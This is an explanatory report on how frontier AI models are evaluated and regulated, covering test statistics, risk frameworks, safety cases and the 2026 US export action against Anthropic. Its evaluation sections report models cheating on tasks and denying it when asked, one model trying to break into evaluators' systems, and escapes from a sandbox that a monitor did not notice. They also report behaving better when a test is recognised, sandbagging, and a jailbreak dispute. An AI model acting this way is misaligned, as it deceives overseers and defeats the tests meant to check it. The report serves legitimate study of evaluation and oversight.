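In a capture-the-flag task, an agent passes if it returns the right piece of text. Some agents get the text by cheating, for example by finding it outside the task, so a pass does not always show that the agent solved the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK study cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

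The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to count the attempts and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the counts are minimums. In one run, the evaluators had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert.

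Cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is. It can also be evidence of a different capability, such as hacking, if the agent broke into the scoring system. To interpret a success, evaluators have to read the record of the run or search it with software. A single record can be millions of words long, and the institute has published several tools for analysing them.

Essays, plans and conversations have no fixed answer to check for, so evaluators often use a second AI model to mark them. This is fast, but the second model may be consistently too harsh or too lenient, so people need to check a sample of its marks.

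Success rates also depend on whether evaluators count refusals. The UK institute tested whether models could get out of a restricted computing environment without alerting a monitor that had access only to their actions. ifeng Tech reports that in the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Across all runs, the success rate is 0.45 × 0.36, or about 16%. The 45% rate is the better measure of ability, while the 16% rate is closer to how often the behaviour would occur if nobody overcame the refusals.

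### Repeated runs

Language models' output is partly random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat each task, but often only five or ten times because long agent runs are expensive.

Suppose an agent tries to break into a simulated hospital network and succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but its true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

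[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of runs (10) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11–60%. If the evaluators did 100 runs and the agent succeeded in 30, the interval would narrow to about 22–40%.

Suppose a different agent fails all 20 of its runs. An agent with a true success rate of p would fail 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the agent's success rate is below about 14%. An attacker who used a tool with a 14% success rate 20 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluators would need about 300 runs without a success.

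Chance can also explain differences between real results. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the UK institute as reporting that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 a month earlier. If two equally good agents had nine successes between them in 10 runs each, their scores would differ by at least three more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

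The precision of a test result depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of runs. If an agent does 5 runs on each of 20 tasks, the evaluators have 100 results, but some tasks may be so easy that it always succeeds and others so hard that it always fails. If every task is one or the other, the 100 results contain only 20 independent pieces of information. NIST's guide to the statistics of language model tests, as summarised by Executive Gov, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is the score on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is an estimate for all similar questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 80%, but if the questions are a random sample, its generalised accuracy could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%. Someone assessing a threat needs the generalised figure, because attackers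 will not limit themselves to the evaluators' questions.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The finding is part of AISI's wider study of oversight, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

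A model can consider that it might be under test without behaving differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is under test. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the records, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% does not conflict with the UK institute's 96%, which measures something different. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

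A model may misbehave much less when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one deliberately obvious situation. But if a similar effect occurred in a government's propensity test, the evaluators could measure 7% for a model that misbehaved about five times as often in ordinary use.

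Good behaviour in a propensity test is weak evidence when the model may have recognised the test. Bad behaviour is still strong evidence, though a model that believes everything is simulated arguably does no real wrong by attacking a simulated person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study done after the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

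Capability tests are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that completes a 32-step network takeover has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network, provided that it did not cheat. A low score is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test could fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes sandbagging from a model appearing safer and more cooperative than it is. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises the UK institute's findings up to December 2025, which were that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying it spontaneously. Later models are more aware of tests, so these findings are now less reassuring.

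To keep a model from recognising a test, evaluators can make the test more realistic, and the AI Security Institute has built a tool that imitates real use. They can also run the same test with and without hints that it is a test and compare the results, as peralice did. A third method is to try to suppress the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic has done with its own models. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators lack if they have only the public interface.

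### The report to the developer

After testing, the evaluators send their findings to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release if there is time. A useful report includes the exact model version, the level of access, the state of the safeguards, the tools and token budget, the number of runs, and how the evaluators handled refusals and cheating. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or tell why another institute got a different score.

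The developer may influence what the public reads about an evaluation. METR (2026) discloses that it drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version. Such a review lets developers correct factual mistakes and remove details that would help attackers, but they also have an interest in milder wording. A published summary is easier to trust when the evaluator explains this arrangement, as METR did.

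Reports can also go out of date before the public sees them. METR made its observations on 23 September from an early snapshot of the model and published them on 9 November.

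## From test results to a judgement of risk

An evaluation report contains scores, success rates and examples of a model's behaviour. Someone still has to decide how dangerous the model is and whether that danger is acceptable. There is much less official guidance on this step than on testing. The international network of institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excluded the interpretation of results from the scope of its best-practice document.

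### Why a test score is not a risk

Kestrel, an invented closed model, takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 test runs, and expert testers need eight hours to find a general way past its safeguards. An assessor could estimate how many successful attacks it would lead to in a year by multiplying three numbers: how many criminals try to use it, what share get past the safeguards, and how often the attack then works.

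| Assumption | Criminals who try | Share past safeguards | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real networks resemble the test | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Real defenders stop most attacks | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Someone publishes a way past the safeguards | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 300 |

A test score of 60% is compatible with either 5 attacks or 300. The network test measured only the success rate, and only in a simulation.

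NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, lists other reasons why a model's capabilities alone don't determine its risk. Misuse also depends on attackers' motives and resources, the products that companies build around a model, and society's defences. Many serious harms require a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Someone planning a chemical attack still needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the substance, and controls on those materials may matter more than any information the model provides.

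### Risk and marginal risk

NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its magnitude. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the two for each scenario and add up the results:

R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

R is the risk over a period such as a year, pᵢ is the probability of scenario i in that period, and sᵢ is its severity, for example in money or lives. The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum will count some harm twice.

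Criminals attacked hospitals long before they had AI, so a decision about one model should depend on the difference that the model makes. This is its marginal risk:

ΔR = R(with the model) − R(without the model)

Suppose that only two scenarios matter for Kestrel.

| Scenario | Yearly probability without Kestrel | Yearly probability with Kestrel | Damage | Added expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
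| Ransomware shuts down a hospital group | 10% | 16% | €50 million | €3 million |
| A cyberattack blacks out a region | 0.1% | 0.3% | €5 billion | €10 million |

Expected damage rises from €10 million to €23 million a year, so the marginal risk is €13 million. Most of it comes from the blackout, although the probability of a blackout rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

Marginal risk can be negative. If hospitals used Kestrel to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and the probability of a shutdown fell to 8%, that scenario would contribute −€1 million.

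The result also depends on what attackers could use without the model. NIST advises developers to take account of the tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models. This is fair to the developer of any single model, but it can hide a gradual increase. If ten successive models each raise the number of attacks by 5%, every release looks minor, but the total increase is 63%. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date.

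### Why most bodies use levels

Public bodies rarely calculate a risk value (R) for a frontier model. NIST's draft describes multiplying impact by likelihood as a widely used approach, but adds that best practices for assessing cyber misuse are "still nascent".

Probabilities are hardest to estimate for the worst scenarios, which have seldom or never happened. With only a few years of records, nobody could detect a rise from one blackout in 1,000 years to three. Past frequencies also become less useful as attackers adapt and models improve. Severity is hard to compare because deaths, a manipulated election and a week without electricity have no common unit.

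Most bodies therefore use ordered levels, such as "moderate" and "critical", or a written judgement with reasons. This allows experts to weigh evidence they cannot quantify and avoid suggesting precision they do not have. But levels can hide large differences. If "unlikely" covers 1% to 10% and "high" damage covers €10 million to €100 million, two scenarios with the same labels could have expected damage of €100,000 and €10 million.

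Many assessments do not even estimate a level of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticises the common practice of comparing test results with a capability threshold and stopping there. That comparison would give the same result for Kestrel whether it led to 5 attacks a year or 300.

### NIST's procedures

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a general guide for organisations of any size and in any sector. It divides the work into four functions:

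- **Govern:** assign responsibility for AI risks and set policies for the whole organisation.
- **Map:** work out how and where people will use a system and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, reduce them and follow up.

The framework deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It advises organisations to stop development or deployment if severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, but they must judge for themselves when that is the case. NIST is revising version 1.0, and under the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the agency must remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

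NIST's draft on misuse is much more specific about frontier models. It has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse. Before training, the developer describes who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete, how the model would help and what harm would follow. It then estimates the likelihood and impact of each case.
2. Plan. The developer matches each expected capability with safeguards.
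3. Protect the model from theft, if theft would create a serious risk.
4. Measure. The developer tests the model's capabilities and has a red team attack its safeguards.
5. Mitigate. The developer adds safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and releases, changes or delays the model.
6. Monitor how people use the model, and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

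The developer makes the judgement at the fifth objective, where it records why the remaining risk is within its own "risk tolerances". NIST suggests a margin of safety, larger for severe or uncertain risks, but doesn't specify a size. It also accepts that a developer's tolerance may change when a model's expected benefits increase. Weighing benefits is reasonable, but it gives a company with a valuable product a reason to accept more risk on other people's behalf.

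The draft's status is weak. NIST released it in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first version. Days later, President Trump revoked an executive order that the draft partly relied on. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy put risk thresholds first among five changes it wanted in the final document. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of regulation, shows that the consultation closed in March 2025 and lists no final version.

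NIST's later guidance is mostly about measurement. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a finished report on the statistics of benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Better measurement would narrow the range of plausible estimates for a model like Kestrel, but an assessor would still need a threshold above which the risk is unacceptable.

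### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives European developers a fuller procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, led the drafting. A company that signs the Code commits to five steps before putting a model with systemic risk on the market.

When identifying risks, the developer must consider four for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each one.

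In the analysis step, the developer gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "critical", a position in a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros.

To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, the developer defines measurable risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, mainly in terms of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and must add a safety margin in case testers missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later or the safeguards fail.

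If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see more than the scores. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

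The assessment continues after release. Developers must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. The cybersecurity category could cover an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which may not count as a serious incident under the AI Act's definition.

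The Code makes some use of marginal risk. A developer does not have to apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, because stealing the less capable model would add little danger.

The developer chooses the tiers, the size of the margin and the method of estimation, and these need only be "appropriate" or state of the art. AI Frontiers welcomes the duty to set the tiers in advance, because a company might otherwise adjust its standards once it has a finished product to release. But the developer can update its framework later if it records what it changed and why.

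METR has published a template for such a framework, including an example of an unacceptable tier for autonomous cyberattacks. It notes that developers can change the wording, which the Code does not prescribe. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company frameworks with the Code. It listed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

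The Code has been final since 10 July 2025. Signing it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

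### China's grades and Japan's guide

TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, added a risk scale to the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that assessors consider where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. They then choose one of five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the experts behind the framework came from government-linked technical bodies, universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

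On 15 July 2026 TC260 released a draft national standard that would turn this idea into a method. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, reports that developers and operators would first classify an application by its setting, its task and the system's capability, then grade it on the probability and severity of harm. The strictest applicable grade would determine the overall level, so an application graded "major" in one area would count as major even if it is low-risk in four others.

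The draft standard grades applications, so the same model could receive a low grade for writing advertisements and a high one for controlling a power station. This reflects risk better than a capability score does, because harm depends on use. It is less helpful for deciding whether to release a general-purpose model, because nobody yet knows all the ways people will use it. The standard would be recommended, not mandatory, but Chinese regulators often use such standards to judge compliance with binding laws. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and remarks on the long consultation. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication.

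The Japan AI Safety Institute published its guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The guide has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk uses, privacy, security and robustness. Under each heading, the institute describes the aim and suggests points to check. The guide helps organisations avoid overlooking a subject, but each organisation decides for itself whether its results are good enough.

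| Document | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023 | Final, voluntary; revision in progress |
| NIST's guide to misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | Draft; comments closed March 2025 |
| NIST's guide to automated benchmarks | First draft, 2026 | Draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST's report on benchmark statistics | February 2026 | Final, advisory |
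| NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework | First draft, August 2026 | Draft; comments closed October 2026 |
| NIST's uplift protocol | Draft, November 2026 | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Final, voluntary; one way to meet binding duties |
| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | 2.0, September 2025 | Final, voluntary |
| China's grading standard | Draft, July 2026 | Draft; would be recommended, not mandatory |
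| Japan's evaluation guide | 1.10, March 2025 | Final, voluntary |

### Safety cases

A grade records an assessor's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. A safety case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

For Kestrel, the main claim might be that selling access to the public for six months will not cause an unacceptable increase in cyberattacks. The simplest argument would be that the model cannot carry out serious attacks, but the network test rules that out. The developer would have to rely on its safeguards instead, and defend claims such as these:

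- Identity checks keep most criminals from opening accounts.
- Those who do open accounts rarely get past the model's refusals and filters.
- Monitoring detects the remaining attackers, and staff block them before they do much damage.

A reviewer can now challenge each claim separately. The eight-hour result supports the second claim only until someone publishes a method, so the case depends heavily on the third claim. The developer has not yet offered evidence for that claim.

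British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil installations. The UK institute has adapted the method to AI. In 2024 it worked with outside researchers on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, and it later helped sketch a safety case that relies on monitoring and restricting an AI agent. British law does not require AI developers to write safety cases. The justification in a Model Report under the EU Code is close to a safety case, particularly because the developer must state what would make its argument fail, though the Code does not use the term. NIST's draft on misuse similarly recommends that developers set out the evidence that their safeguards are adequate.

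The main danger with a safety case is that whoever writes it usually wants it to succeed. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed serious hazards. Independent reviewers can reduce this problem if they have enough time and access, but they would still need someone to define "unacceptable" in the main claim.

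### One model in three procedures

Suppose Kestrel's developer follows NIST's draft on misuse. The developer describes a likely attacker, such as a ransomware gang that targets hospitals, and considers three ways the model might increase the threat. The gang might carry out more attacks with the same staff, the gang might succeed at harder attacks, or people who previously lacked the skills might start attacking too. The developer compares these effects with what existing tools allow. It also compares its testers with the gang, which could spend weeks on the safeguards that experts defeated in eight hours. The developer then estimates the remaining risk, adds a margin and decides whether to release the model. NIST gives detailed advice on all of this except the size of the margin and the level of risk that should stop a release.

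Cyberattacks are one of the risks that the EU Code requires the developer to assess. The developer's framework might already place a model that takes over a simulated network in more than half of runs in a high tier, where safeguards must withstand 40 hours of expert attack. Kestrel's safeguards lasted eight hours, so the developer would have to improve them or restrict the release. But the developer chose the 40-hour requirement itself. If it had chosen six hours and could defend that figure, it could sell Kestrel with its present safeguards. The AI Office would receive the reasoning by release day and could use its enforcement powers if it disagreed, but the Code does not set a maximum level of risk for officials to apply.

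Under US Executive Order 14409, the developer could ask the government to test Kestrel on the classified cyber benchmark. The White House text refers only to the model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so the strength of its safeguards may not affect the designation. Ignoring safeguards makes sense because attackers might steal the model or find a way past them. If the Director of the NSA designates Kestrel as a covered frontier model, the developer can voluntarily give the government access and release the model early to trusted partners. The published order has no step for estimating the probability or severity of harm, or for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Designation would therefore mean only that Kestrel needs special handling, and would not imply that it is too dangerous to sell.

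| | NIST's misuse draft | EU Code | US classified procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Remaining risk against the developer's tolerance | Risk against the developer's tiers, with a safety margin | Cyber capability against a secret threshold |
| Role of safeguards | Reduce the estimated risk | Reduce the estimated risk | None stated |
| Who decides | Developer | Developer, subject to later action by the AI Office | Director of the NSA on the designation; developer on release |
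| Missing public criterion | Acceptable risk; size of margin | Acceptable risk; size of margin | The threshold; when a wider release is safe |

A developer could complete all three procedures honestly and still have no public standard for judging whether Kestrel's 5 to 300 attacks a year are too many.

### How much risk is too much

Other dangerous industries do have numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industrial hazard should not normally expose a member of the public to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000. Designers of large airliners aim to limit each type of catastrophic failure to about one in a billion flight hours. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), pointed to nuclear safety and aviation as models for AI. They favoured numerical tiers because these connect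 a dangerous capability with the harm people can expect from it.

Without an outside limit, companies that profit from a release decide how much danger the public should bear. Two developers could get the same test results for equally capable models and make opposite decisions about release, without either breaking a rule. Competition makes releasing more attractive.

The usual reply is that the evidence does not yet support a numerical limit. Aircraft engineers have decades of records of similar component failures. AI assessors have few serious incidents to study, and their tests may not predict what happens outside the laboratory. Attackers also change their methods in response to defences. A numerical limit might therefore encourage false precision. Kestrel's developer could choose assumptions that produce an estimate of 5 attacks and present it as a scientific finding.

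This reply is right about the estimates but is a much weaker objection to setting a limit. Setting a limit means choosing how much harm society will accept in exchange for a model's benefits, and better tests cannot settle that. A decision is also sometimes possible with uncertain estimates. Under every assumption in the first table, Kestrel would pass if the limit were 1,000 additional attacks a year and fail if it were two. The result would be uncertain only if the limit were between 5 and 300. In that case, the government could require developers to use the highest plausible estimate, which would give them a reason to collect better evidence or strengthen their safeguards.

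A limit on the number of attacks each model may add would need to be combined with a limit on the total. Twenty models that each added 45 attacks would all be under a limit of 50, but together they would add 900.

For some harms, even a rough range would be guesswork. Manipulation of public opinion is hard to quantify, and there is no record of AI systems escaping human control on a large scale. The Oxford group suggests using numbers where they work and a systematic qualitative method elsewhere. In its draft, NIST also recommends that developers compare earlier risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released. A few years of such comparisons would show whose estimates are reliable.

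Officials could also set a public criterion without using probabilities. For example, they could say that a developer should not sell general access to a model that can take over a defended network in most runs unless its safeguards withstand 200 hours of expert attack. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary and would need frequent revision, but developers could plan for them and outsiders could argue about them. The lack of good probabilities is a sound reason to avoid a precise limit on expected harm, but it does not explain why there is no public limit of any kind, especially as the American order already requires officials to set a threshold for cyber capability.

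## Negotiations over access and release

In June and July 2026, US officials decided who could use three of the most capable American models before the government had finished its procedure for assessing them. They negotiated with each developer separately and published no test that a model had to pass. Before June, the government and developers had mostly worked together through voluntary testing agreements.

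### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, the US centre signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The centre planned to test new models and, in close collaboration with the UK institute, suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

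The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI focus on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and that testing can take place in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that the centre convenes.

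The UK institute, which also tests models with their developers' consent, was one of several bodies that tried to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the combined testing, including work by the US government and Anthropic itself, took thousands of hours.

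These arrangements give evaluators early access and developers free expert criticism. But NIST's announcements do not name any result that would delay a release or any deadline for the evaluators. A developer can stop cooperating, and one that cooperates fully has no assurance that another part of the government will accept the evaluators' opinion.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic restricted access to the first Mythos model in April 2026 on its own initiative, and no official had to approve the decision or its choice of partners. It called the partner programme Project Glasswing.

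The White House then began to consider a larger role. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that by early May officials were discussing an executive order on testing new models. One source said the work had started before Mythos caused alarm about hacking. Officials disagreed about how much power to take. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. Other options included a formal government review.

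The dispute delayed the order for weeks, and the version that President Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's maximum access from 90 days to 30. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials while they developed this approach. This involvement did not protect the company when the Commerce Department acted against it under a different law ten days after the signing.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

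Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required that approval, and the source did not explain who gave it or what standard they used.

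At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

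#### The government's account

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises.

According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, the export restriction was a reluctant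 last resort.

#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

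The company obeyed the letter but objected to the standard behind it. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model. The UK institute's testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have examined, which supports this argument.

#### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

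Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check, and Amazon and the government both took part in the review. The reported passages of Lutnick's letters include no test results that contradict the claim. If older models can do the same thing, the jailbreak added very little risk. The government could still have worried about what might come next, since only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5.

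They also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Sacks says the company refused a request. Reuters' source says the administration first contacted Anthropic on the same Friday as the letter, which would have left it only hours. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick when his department first raised the problem and how much time Anthropic had to fix it. They also asked which tests supported the decision and whether officials had judged every developer's models by the same standard.

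Some observers suspected that the export restriction was retaliation. Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic was challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export restriction. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the action by describing its own product as a munition. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes retaliation a less complete explanation, although that request concerned a model OpenAI had not yet launched, whereas Anthropic received a legal order about two models it was already supplying.

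### Whether remote use is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive civilian goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Export Administration Regulations, which contain the detailed rules, also cover "deemed exports", which happen inside the United States. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a visiting Canadian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

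The department usually makes such restrictions through public rules. An "is informed" letter is faster because it imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and the government does not publish them. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it.

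Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

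Whether these provisions apply depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and customers never receive them. A restriction on the weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem.
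- **Dangerous outputs.** The regulations define "technology" broadly enough that instructions or code for a cyberattack might qualify. On this theory, Anthropic would export something only when the model gave a foreigner a dangerous answer, so the case for a total ban would depend on how well its filters worked.
- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest theory and the closest to what Lutnick ordered. A designer in Paris who asked Fable 5 to improve a menu would receive an export.

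The third theory conflicts with the department's earlier position. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies rely on these opinions, and the department still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use. The bill suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes write a disputed power into law only to remove doubt.

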